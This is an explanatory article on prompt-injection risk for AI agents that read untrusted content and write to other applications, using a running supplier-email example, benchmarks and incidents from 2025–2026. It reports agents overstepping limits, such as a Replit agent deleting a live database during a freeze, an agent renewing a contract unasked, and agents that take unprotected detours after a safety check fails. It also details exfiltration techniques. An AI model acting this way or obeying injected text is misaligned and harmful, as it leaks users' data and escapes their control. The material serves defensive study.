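# Letting AI agents write to other applications: security risks, permissions and the value of follow-up turns

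## What happens when an agent reads one application and writes to another?

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can call tools and see their results. A tool can be anything a developer exposes to the model, such as an inbox search, a calendar lookup or a function that posts a message. Consumer products now offer many such tools. OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) describes connected apps that retrieve information from services such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and SharePoint and write back to them. An agent with several such connections can read a text in one service and act on it in another, and the user often barely knows the person who wrote that text.

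A language model sometimes follows instructions it finds in text it reads, as though the user had typed them. The term for this, prompt injection, dates from 2022. The harm an injected instruction can do depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can only search an inbox and answer its user can mislead that user. If it can also send mail and post in chat channels, it can leak the inbox or deceive the user's colleagues. Taking away write access would remove much of this danger, but it would also prevent agents from doing a good part of what people want them for.

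### The agent loop

The model itself only produces output; in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it "never runs anything on its own". A task proceeds like this:

1. The application sends the model the user's request, together with a description of each available tool and the arguments it takes.
2. The model outputs either ordinary text or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments.
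3. Software outside the model executes the call. For most tools this is the developer's own code; for a few, such as web search, the model's provider runs it.
4. The application sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's tool call and the result.
5. The model produces its next output from all of that. Another tool call sends the process back to step 3, and a plain answer normally ends the loop.

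OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle and lists what goes back to the model each time: the tool definitions, the user's prompt, the tool call and its output. The model therefore works from one growing text, its context, and an early result is still there when the model makes a much later call. A follow-up turn is anything the model does after a tool result comes back, whether it answers the user, asks a question or calls another tool.

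An ordinary office request will serve as the example from here on. A user tells an agent, "Read the supplier's email thread, tell me what they propose, ask me which delivery date I want, and post the agreed date in the team's chat channel." The supplier's emails are untrusted content, meaning that someone other than the user or the developer wrote them.

| Step | What happens | Kind of step | Supplier's text in the context? |
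|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent finds and opens the email thread | Read | Enters here |
| 2 | The agent tells the user what the supplier proposes | Talks only to the user | Yes |
| 3 | The agent asks which delivery date the user wants | Talks only to the user | Yes |
| 4 | The user names a date | User's input | Yes |
| 5 | The agent posts the date in the team's channel | Write | Yes |
| 6 | The agent tells the user that the post is up | Talks only to the user | Yes |

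The agent writes to the other application only in step 5. When the model composes the post, its context contains both the user's answer and the supplier's text, which has been there for the whole conversation.

### Why the model cannot keep instructions and data apart

*AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a step of the loop as a function. In slightly simpler notation than the paper's, T = A(S, U, H, C), where A is the agent, S the developer's standing instructions, U the user's request, H the history of earlier calls and results, and C whatever content the agent has just retrieved. The output T is either nothing or the name of a tool and the arguments for it. An attacker who writes emails cannot change S or U, but he can add text to C, which the agent also uses to choose the tool. The supplier could, for instance, put a line in white letters at the bottom of an email telling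 the agent to look up competing quotes in the inbox and send them along.

Older software has had a similar problem, SQL injection, which programmers have largely solved. An attacker types text into a web form, and the database behind the form executes part of it as a command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the value to the database separately, so that the database engine can never interpret the value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns security professionals not to expect a fix of this kind for language models. A model predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from a single sequence of tokens, without separating commands from values. In David C's example, a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve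 it for interview, and no component of the model marks that sentence as data.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, attribute prompt injection to instructions and data sharing one natural-language channel. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, attribute it to the lack of any formal way to tell the two apart. Developers can train a model to prioritise the user's instructions, or add markers that label retrieved text as data. Both can make a successful injection less likely, but neither enforces the separation between instructions and data that a parameterised query does. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers mitigated SQL injection.

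Some authors distinguish direct injection, where the person typing to the model is the attacker, from indirect injection, where the attack arrives in content the model retrieves. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one term for both. The supplier's email would be an indirect injection, the kind that matters for an agent working across applications.

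An attacker does not always need to plant an instruction. Girrens and Wang point out that an agent can carry out exactly the sequence of actions the user intended and still serve the attacker, if one of the arguments is a value the attacker chose. For example, the agent might copy the attacker's bank account number from an invoice into a payment. In the supplier example, the user picks the date, which protects only that value. If the user had also asked the agent to post the delivery address, the address would have come straight from the supplier.

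### Read actions, write actions and writes across applications

A read action only retrieves information, while a write action changes data or sends information somewhere. Product settings already roughly follow this distinction. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a permission level that lets ChatGPT read from a connected app without asking but requires it to ask before making changes. OpenAI says some actions may need more review, such as sending a message or an invitation, editing or deleting a file, changing who has access to something, and buying things.

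Applications need a way to identify which tools can write. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting tools to models, lets developers mark a tool as read-only, as destructive (it can delete or overwrite data, not just add it) or as "open-world" (it deals with outside parties) (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An unmarked tool is assumed to be able to write, destructive and open-world. The marks are only hints. A dishonest server can label a tool read-only and use it to delete files, so an application should rely on the marks only if it trusts the server.

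Fetching a web page can also be a write by the definition above. If the agent builds the page's address from text in the inbox, the request sends that text to whoever runs the website. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that even an answer to the user can leak data through a link with private information embedded in it. The table's label "Talks only to the user" therefore holds only if the chat window does not load such links automatically.

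An agent can do serious damage even when it reads and writes within a single application. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of common software vulnerabilities, gives an example in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. A developer building an assistant to summarise incoming mail installs a mail extension that can also send mail. An attacker then sends an email that gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to him.

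A cross-application write, one that an agent makes in one application after reading content from another, changes who can reach whom. Anyone with the user's address can put text in the inbox, but only members can post in the team's channel, and they tend to believe what they read there. Once an agent reads the inbox and posts in the channel, anyone who can email the user has an indirect route to those members. Reviewing either connection alone would not reveal that route. The Model Context Protocol project makes this point about its own standard. Users combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session, and a tool that searches email can't be judged safe or dangerous without knowing what else the agent can do.

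Even when the recipient is fixed, malicious text in one application can still affect what an agent writes to another. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss an assistant that must send today's calendar to the user's boss. If the assistant commits to two calls before it reads anything, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address, a malicious calendar entry cannot add more calls, but it can still rewrite the body of the email.

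### The confused deputy

This pattern is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

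A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own licence and its user's, with no way to state which one it was using for a given write. An agent's tool call has the same gap. It contains a tool name and some arguments, but no field that records whose words led to it. When the agent posts in the team's channel, the chat service checks that the user's account may post there, and that check passes whether the text came from the user or the supplier.

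Hardy's solution was the capability, an object that both identifies a file and authorises whoever holds it to write to that file. A customer would have to give the compiler a capability for the debugging output file, and a customer without access to the billing file couldn't provide a capability for it. Some of this carries over to agents, since a developer can give an agent a connection that can only post to one channel. But what the agent reads can still influence what it writes in the post. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that developers can fix the compiler but can only reduce the likelihood and impact of a model's confusion.

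He also repeats a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes information from some party should drop to that party's privileges. Applied literally, the rule would stop the supplier task at step 5. The supplier cannot post in the team's channel, so an agent that has read his emails could not either. This would be safe, but the user would have to post the date by hand.

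### Measuring usefulness and safety together

An agent that refuses every request is perfectly secure, so testing security alone is not very informative. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore report three figures. Two of them use security cases, each of which pairs a user's task with an attacker's task.

- **Utility without attack** (they call it benign utility) is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody is attacking.
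- **Utility under attack** is the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task with no adversarial side effects.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of security cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

Suppose the supplier's hidden line is an instruction to forward competitors' quotes. If the agent posts the date and forwards nothing, the case counts towards utility under attack. If it forwards the quotes, the attack has succeeded, even if the agent also posts the date in the channel and the user notices nothing wrong. If the injected text only confuses the agent, so that it neither posts the date nor forwards the quotes, the case counts towards neither figure, although the user's task was not done.

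The benchmark behind these measures, AgentDojo, simulates an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud storage, a Slack team chat with web access, a travel agency, and a bank. Its first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same setting gives 629 cases. A user task might be to count the day's appointments, and an injection task to email a security code to the attacker. The attacker's text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. Ordinary code judges the outcome by comparing the state of the simulated applications before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because a good injection might hijack it too.

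Researchers still rely on it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four settings, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports that there are now over 900 task combinations.

Ying and colleagues' undefended agent solved 85.0% of user tasks on AgentDojo without attack. When an injected message presented the attacker's task as important, utility fell to 57.7% and the attack succeeded in 45.1% of cases. These add up to more than 100%, so in some cases the agent apparently did both tasks and got credit for the user's, which a strict reading of the definition would not allow. When the researchers inserted the attacker's task without this framing, the attack succeeded in only 2.8% of cases. The attack success rate therefore depends on both the agent and the attack, and a low rate may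 only mean that the attack was poor. A real attacker can try several wordings, so Debenedetti and colleagues also count a case as lost if any attack in a collection succeeds.

A defence can also stop attacks but make the agent much less useful. Ying and colleagues tested a small classifier that ends the run whenever it flags an injection. It reduced the success rate of the "important" message to 3.6%, but utility without attack fell from 85.0% to 40.0%.

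In 17% of AgentDojo's original cases, the tools that the user's task requires are also enough for the attack. The supplier example can easily be such a case, because an attacker who wants a phishing link in the team's channel needs only the posting tool that the agent must have anyway. The closest match in the benchmark is the Slack setting, where agents browse web pages and post in channels. There, the attacks of Debenedetti and colleagues succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. They suggest that one reason is that attackers control a large part of what the tools return in that setting. Newer models may well do better, but the agent in the supplier example also reads outsiders' text and then posts to colleagues.

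The other feature is that every task starts with a clean context and a single instruction. The benchmark has no equivalent of step 4 of the example, where the user answers a question after the agent has read the supplier's emails. It also leaves out an attack that Debenedetti and colleagues themselves describe, in which the injected text tells the agent to wait until the user gives it a task with the right tools. Girrens and Wang have since built an extension, AgentDojo-MQ, that links tasks into sequences of several requests so that such delayed attacks can be measured.

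## What can go wrong once an agent can write?

The supplier in the example needs only an email that the agent will read during an ordinary task, not malware or an account at the user's company.

### What the attacker controls

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a threat model that fits the supplier well. The text he plants can be an open request, a disguised instruction, a step that applies only under some condition, or a value he hopes the agent will copy into a call. It can appear in prose or in a structured field such as a subject line. He cannot change the user's request, the tool descriptions or the software that executes the calls.

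The outsider usually cannot talk to the agent either. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the outsider could not query the assistant. He sent an email and relied on the victim occasionally asking Copilot for something, such as a summary of recent messages. The email contained only text, so a spam filter had little reason to stop it. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

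What counts as a successful attack needs some care, because an agent that reads email is supposed to respond to what the emails contain. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* puts the test at the moment when software executes a call. With the notation slightly simplified:

Violation(c) = Execute(c) ∧ ¬Permitted(c | U, X)

Here c is a tool call with its arguments, U is the user's request and X is everything that has legitimately happened in the task so far. A violation is a call that runs although neither U nor X authorises it. If untrusted content induced the call, the violation is also a successful injection. An agent that quotes the supplier's hidden line to the user commits no violation, and neither does one that tries to obey the line if the software refuses the call. The paper counts only calls with outside effects: disclosing information, changing data, changing who has access, or committing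 to a purchase or booking.

This allows for legitimate influence. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, the agent has to take the file's identifier from a search result, which fills in a detail of the user's request. But if the same search result contained a line requesting a copy for a stranger, following it would add a recipient the user never named. It can be hard to tell what is "permitted" because people rarely spell out everything a request allows.

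### What the attacker can gain

An attacker's best-known goal is to steal data, as in the example of the competitors' quotes. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a company cannot always undo a disclosure. It can delete a bad chat message, but a supplier who has seen rivals' prices will still know them.

The supplier could also have the agent post messages as the user, which can do harm without any confidential information leaving the company. For example, the agent might post in the team's channel that the supplier has changed banks and that finance should use the new account number. The message would appear under the user's name, so his colleagues would have no reason to suspect that someone else wrote it.

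Tampering with a write that the user did request is harder to notice. The record of tool calls looks normal because the agent makes one post, in the right channel at the right time. But the post gives a later date than the user chose or leaves out a condition they insisted on.

An attacker may also want to hide information. The supplier could have the agent archive a rival's offer or delete the email that carried the injection. Hiding information does not always require a write action. In Reddy and Gujral's case, the email asked Copilot not to mention it in the answer, so the victim had no sign that an outside message had influenced the answer. A similar instruction could make the agent leave a price increase out of its summary in step 2 of the supplier example.

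Finally, the agent's post can carry an injection. If a colleague later asks her own agent to summarise the channel, that agent reads the supplier's instructions under the name of a trusted team member. Any filter based on authorship would let the instructions through. OpenAI's guide lists harmful influence that persists across tasks or users as a class of failure to test for. An injection can also take effect later in the same conversation, when the user makes another request.

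How much harm these failures can do depends on what OpenAI's guide calls the maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome an agent can cause before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. For an agent that can only post in one channel, the maximum effect is a false or malicious message to a known group of people.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent is vulnerable to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content through which an attacker can reach the model, and a way of communicating externally that could carry the data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft.

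Willison observes that vendors usually respond to a reported leak by promptly blocking the route the data took. They cannot do this when a user has connected one company's inbox to another company's web tool.

The trifecta test misses some of the attacks in the supplier example. Suppose the agent reads private mail and untrusted text but can write only to the internal channel and has no way to send data outside. It passes the test because it lacks the third element, but the supplier can still use it to announce false bank details, change the date or plant instructions for a colleague's agent. These attacks need untrusted content and a write tool, and most don't depend on private data.

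Willison says explicitly that he is writing about stolen data, so this is a limit on the test's scope, not a mistake. In security terms, the trifecta covers confidentiality (who can learn something) but largely omits integrity (whether data and messages are what they should be). Meta's later Rule of Two widens the third element to include any change of state.

### How reading can send data

A tool can communicate externally without having "send" in its name. If an agent requests a page from a supplier's server and includes a competitor's price in the address, the supplier can find the price in his server's log, even if the page does not exist. The developer may have labelled the tool that made the request as read-only in good faith.

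*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises a demonstration of this kind called ShadowLeak. Researchers connected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to Gmail and let it browse the web. An email with invisible instructions led the agent to collect sensitive information from the inbox and visit a web address containing that information. The researchers reported that the attack worked in all their repeated controlled tests. Because the request came from the service's own servers, the victim's browser and the company's monitoring software might show no trace of it.

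A chat window that loads an image from an address the model composed leaks data in the same way. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a September 2025 case in which a search tool in the note-taking product Notion accepted a full web address in place of search terms. Hidden text in a PDF could get the agent to "search" for an address containing the user's client list. In a May 2026 case, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval, apparently because this was assumed to be harmless, but opening such an email loaded external images and so could pass data to an attacker.

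Developers often restrict an agent to a list of approved destinations, but an attacker may be able to use one of them. Salesforce's list still contained a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received the leaked data there. The list for Anthropic's Claude Cowork contained Anthropic's own API, which accepts file uploads from any account holder, including an attacker.

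An agent can leak private data just by choosing which links to follow, as a case from July 2026 showed. Anthropic had limited the web-fetching tool in its Claude chat product to addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so the model could not compose an address containing private data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, and Ayush Paul used this to extract the user's name, home city and employer. A website can offer one link for each letter of the alphabet, and the same again on each page that follows. An agent tricked into looking for the user's profile there spells out the user's name by following the links, and the site logs each choice. Each choice among 26 links conveys up to about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links found in fetched pages.

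OpenAI now offers an optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that restricts outgoing requests with fixed rules instead of a model's judgement. Injected text can still affect an answer's accuracy, according to OpenAI's help page. Willison welcomes the feature but infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined data thief.

### Documented cases from 2025 and 2026

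Security researchers found most of the known flaws of this kind, and vendors generally fixed them before any known attack. The exception among the cases below is Cline, where an outsider published software without permission.

EchoLeak, which Microsoft and the security firm Aim Labs made public in June 2025, began with an email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the instructions in the email. Copilot could not send email by itself, but it wrote an answer containing an image whose address included confidential information. When the employee's application tried to load the image, it sent that information out without the employee clicking anything.

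Microsoft had defences against each stage. A classifier looked for injections, but the attackers phrased the email as a normal business request. A filter removed external links from answers but missed one way of formatting them. The application refused to load images from unapproved domains, but a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list would fetch an outside address on request. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025 and said it knew of no attack on a customer. According to Reddy and Gujral, it has also begun to strip links and images of this type from external content, and reportedly lets customers keep outside messages away from Copilot in some contexts. Copilot may then miss information the user needs.

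In June 2026, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) described another leak of this kind, in which a Copilot flaw exposed two-factor login codes and other sensitive data. In December, the researchers who discovered EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more routes under the name ReLeak. Each started with an email and sent internal data to an outside server, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. In one, Bing fetched an image address that Copilot had composed. In another, Copilot created an office document containing an address, and Microsoft's background software opened that address. The third used Copilot's code-running tool, which should have had no access to the outside network. Microsoft patched all three between September and November, and Cato knew of no affected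 customers. Blocking one route evidently does little to prevent others, because the underlying weakness is that Copilot follows instructions in the email.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows an agent writing across applications, or at least moving private data into a public place. GitHub hosts software projects, and its MCP server lets an agent work with them. Invariant Labs placed a malicious issue (a public bug report) in a user's public project. The user asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the malicious issue, then read the user's private projects and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could see. These details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to another continent. Claude Desktop, the application in the test, asks for approval of each tool call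 by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

Every tool worked as its developers intended, so Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by repairing its server. GitHub has still made the problem harder to exploit. In August GitHub (2025) began scanning what agents send to public projects and blocking anything that looks like a password or access key, though this would not catch a salary. In December GitHub (2025) announced that the server now strips invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests, but this does not remove instructions in plain view. It also introduced an optional lockdown mode for public projects that withholds text from anyone without permission to change the code. This keeps outsiders' instructions from reaching the agent, but it also withholds the public bug reports that a maintainer may want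 the agent to help with.

In the Cline case, no human user was involved at the moment of attack. Cline, which makes a coding agent, set up a Claude-based agent in December 2025 to sort incoming issues on its GitHub project. Any GitHub user could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands (direct instructions to the computer), so an instruction in an issue's title could make it run an attacker's program. Rizwan (2026), writing for Cline in *Post-mortem*, explains that the agent's GitHub permissions were quite narrow. It could read the code and write to issues, but it could not change the code. However, the agent's job shared temporary storage with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. A program in the first job could plant files there for the second to pick up, and the second had the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

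The researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no useful reply, as he recounts in *Clinejection*. After he published it on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February an unknown party used the still-valid credential to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate program that users had not asked for. That version stayed up for about eight hours. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the shared storage weeks earlier, but he could not establish that whoever did so had got in through the issue-sorting agent.

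Cline has since dropped that agent, stopped using shared storage in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced long-lived credentials with proof of origin for each release. It says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell. None of the agent's listed permissions covered publishing software, so the case is a warning about judging an agent by such a list.

### How often attacks succeed against current models

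Published attack success rates against the best models are now far lower than in AgentDojo's early days. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public tracker in December 2026; iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report its results. Developers publish their own figures in system cards, the safety documents that accompany their models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and TechFeed give Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, and Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) gives those for the newer GPT-6 Sol.

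| Model | Test | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker, within 15 attacks | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan tracker, within 15 attacks | 2.5% | iAfrica |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Gray Swan tracker | 64.7% | Fakti.bg |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Gray Swan tracker, within 15 attacks | 94.3% | iAfrica |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and screen control, one attempt | 0.2% | TechFeed |
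| Claude Opus 5 | The same scenarios, 15 attempts | 2.0% | TechFeed, The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect-injection tests, average | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect-injection test | 2.87% (from 97.13% robustness) | Cross |

These rows are not a ranking, because the tests use different attacks and give the attacker different numbers of tries. The gap between the top and bottom of Gray Swan's results is still informative, because those models were all tested on the same tracker. Anyone can download and run Nvidia's Nemotron and Moonshot's Kimi. If a company builds an agent on one of them, the model itself may provide very little protection against attacks.

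An attack is more likely to succeed if the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt against Opus 5 had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3%. The measured rate is lower, at 2.0%, which suggests that attacks tend to fail repeatedly in the same places. That reduces the risk to a single user, but an attacker who emails a thousand people whose agents each fail 0.2% of the time can still expect two successes.

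Attacks succeed even more often when the attacker adapts. TechFeed reports that single attempts against the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded 0.5% of the time on the 28 scenarios. But VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's system card, reports that an attacker program that adjusted its attacks succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards switched on. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, which is why OpenAI trained a model specifically to find new attacks.

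An agent that resists every attack in a test may still fail against a new one, because the test covers only a fixed collection of attacks. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic made 720 injection attempts against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running with an automatic safety check, and none succeeded. Shortly afterwards, the researcher Johann Rehberger built an attack aimed at that setup, and it succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample, according to *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026).

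Short test scenarios also may not resemble office work. *FrontierBreach* tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and PromptArmor, which created it, claims that its attacks succeed more often against leading models than those in any other benchmark. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits from alarming results, but it is plausible that attacks succeed more often in long tasks. The supplier task, with a long email thread and a question to the user in the middle, is closer to PromptArmor's tasks than to a test with a single hostile web page.

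### Unrequested writes without an attacker

A violation, as defined earlier, does not require an attacker. An agent can execute a call that nobody permitted because it misjudged what the task included. For instance, after the user picks a date, the agent might write to the supplier accepting the offer when the user only wanted to tell his team.

In an accounting example from OpenAI's guide, an agent that processes invoices notices that the subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, which would delay its work, so it tries to renew it. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, but renewing means entering into a contract, which no one asked the agent to do. An employee would probably have checked with a manager, and conventional software would have stopped because it had no rule for renewals. The agent can go ahead because it has access to the payment system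 and can find a reason to use it.

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent on Replit, a platform for building software, had deleted his live database during a freeze on changes. The agent had the access it needed to do this, and his instruction not to change anything was only text in its context, so it didn't restrict that access.

In a more recent case, described in TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, the agent was mostly following directions. An engineer asked a coding assistant to review some proposed changes, and the project's instructions pointed it to an access key in a configuration file that also held production passwords and credentials for a personnel system. The assistant needed only the key, but it read the whole file in ten sessions over three weeks, and each time the contents went to an external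 AI service. When it came across a copy of the project without that file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables (settings that often include passwords) and exposed more secrets. It then told the engineer about the leak and advised replacing the secrets. The account comes from NordLayer, which sells monitoring for such tools, so it calls for some caution, but nothing in it depends on an unusual failure.

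## What do the turns after a tool call contribute?

In the supplier example, the agent writes to another application in only one of the four follow-up turns, when it makes the post. In the other three, it just talks to the user. If other tasks resemble this one, a developer could withhold permission to write to other applications and still keep most of the benefit of follow-up turns.

### What each kind of turn needs

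To summarise a result, the model must see the user's request and the retrieved text. For the supplier's email thread, it must see every line, including any in white letters. The summary goes to the user, so the agent needs only the tool that fetched the emails.

A clarifying question needs much the same material, because the agent often can't tell what is missing until it has read something. For example, it needs to know which delivery dates the supplier offers before it can sensibly ask which one the user wants. The user answers a clarifying question in their own words, whereas a confirmation prompt asks them to approve a call the agent has already composed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) treats confirmation prompts as a separate security mechanism.

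An agent can refine a query or a draft. If a search for the supplier's name returns forty emails, the agent looks at them, adds a month to the query and searches again. If the user wants a draft shortened, the agent needs the draft and the user's comments. It can revise a draft in the chat window without a tool, but if the draft is in a shared document, each revision is another write to that document.

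To recover from a failed call, the agent needs to see the call and the error message. For example, if it tried to post in a channel that someone has renamed, it can look up the new name and try again with the permission it already had. To recover from a failed search, it needs only the search tool.

Choosing the next action is the most open-ended function of a follow-up turn, because the model can use everything it has found so far and call any of its tools. For example, an email might mention an attachment, which the agent then opens in another read operation. The agent needs to write to a second application only when the task is to pass something on.

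| Function | What the model must see | Whom or what it addresses | Does it need a write action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising a result | The request and the retrieved text | The user | No |
| Asking a clarifying question | The request and enough of the text to notice a gap | The user | No |
| Refining a query | The earlier query and its results | The same search tool | No, but the query itself may go to an outside service |
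| Refining a draft | The draft and the user's comments | The user, or the application that holds the draft | Only if the draft is outside the chat |
| Recovering from a failed call | The call and the error message | Usually the same tool | Only if the failed call was a write |
| Choosing the next action | Everything found so far | Any available tool | Only if the next step changes or sends something |
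| Passing a result on | The result and its destination | Another application | Yes, a cross-application write |

Without the posting tool, the agent in the supplier example could still find the thread, summarise it, ask about the date and write the post, but the user would have to paste it into the channel. Preventing the agent from seeing tool results, as some secure designs do, would be more limiting, because every function in the table depends on seeing a result.

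### Harm without a write tool

An answer to the user can be harmful, contrary to the assumption behind the table's "No" for summaries. An injected line could make the agent report that a rival's offer has expired, and the user might then accept the supplier's terms himself. The answer could also include a link labelled "the revised contract" that leads to a fake login page. Users may well trust a link from their own assistant more than the same link in a stranger's email.

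Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore apply their security principle to an agent's answers as well as its tool calls. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input should not be able to trigger a consequential action or a harmful response to the user. Showing links as plain text in the chat window removes part of this risk, but the agent can still make a false statement, which the user can catch only by opening the original email.

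Clarifying questions have the same weakness. The supplier could get the agent to offer the user a choice between two late dates and leave out the early one. He could also get it to ask for a login code "to continue". The user's answer would put the code into the agent's context, although an agent with no outgoing channel could not send it anywhere.

Search queries are a more awkward case because an agent can leak private data just by doing its job well, without any attacker. Its first web search usually contains little more than the user's own words, but a refined search also contains details from what it has read since. An agent checking whether the supplier's price is fair would search for the product, the quantity and perhaps the price, all of which go to the search provider. A prompt injection could also make the agent add a competitor's quote to the query, and if the tool accepts web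 addresses, as Notion's did, the attacker can receive the data directly. Once an agent has read private mail, its web searches should therefore be treated as writes, though searches confined to the user's own inbox don't have this problem.

Agents can also recover by using a different tool, not just the "same tool" in the table. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do when a protective step fails, such as a scan for sensitive information before an upload. Their attacker makes the scanning service unavailable without planting any text, for instance by using up a request quota that the service shares with an application he controls. The agent still tries to finish the task and may find another way to upload the file.

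The researchers ran seven models on twelve kinds of task involving files, uploads and database queries. Of 249 runs that ended normally after a fault in the protective step, 41 went on to perform the sensitive operation without the required protection. When the fault hit a random step, 9 of 247 runs did so. In 39 of these 50 cases the agent completed the user's task, so a user who checked only the result would not have noticed the missing protection. Telling the agent about the failure did not reliably prevent the problem. In a further experiment, agents planned unprotected operations in 68 runs after receiving genuine notice that a check had failed. A developer who wants recovery to stay within the original permissions has to enforce that outside the model.

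### The value of seeing tool results

Several research groups have measured the value of feedback by removing it. *SimuVerity* (2026) did this with Claude Opus 4.8 and Simulink, a program for building and simulating models of physical systems. The researchers picked ten tasks, from different engineering fields, on which the agent did well with all its tools. They then disabled simulation but still let the agent build, inspect and compile its models. Its average score fell from 78.46 to 7.88, and the share of its models that would run fell from 100% to 33%. Some decline was likely on a second try because the tasks were chosen for their high scores, but not one nearly this large.

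*AutoformBench* (2026) found a similar drop in mathematics. Models had to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. With all their tools, they solved 36 to 45 of 72 problems. Without the two tools that run Lean and return its errors, Gemini solved one and GPT-5.6 Sol solved four. Removing only the interactive Lean tool made little difference, presumably because the models could still get the same errors from the other tool.

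The effect is much smaller for software repair. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) tested coding agents on 200 problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports on GitHub. Claude Code fixed 64% when it could run code and 63% when it could not, and it used 56% fewer tokens when it could not. Commercial agents often finished in a single edit whether or not they could run code. When they failed, their patch had usually passed the checks they ran themselves, so the feedback wrongly suggested that the patch was correct.

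*ExecCritic* (2026) supports this explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, GPT-5.6's success rate rose from 81.5% to 85.7% when it used tests it had written itself. A smaller Qwen model's rate fell from 61.2% to 57.3% with its own tests, but rose to 65.3% with tests written by GPT-5.6. How much a follow-up turn helps evidently depends on the quality of the result it responds to.

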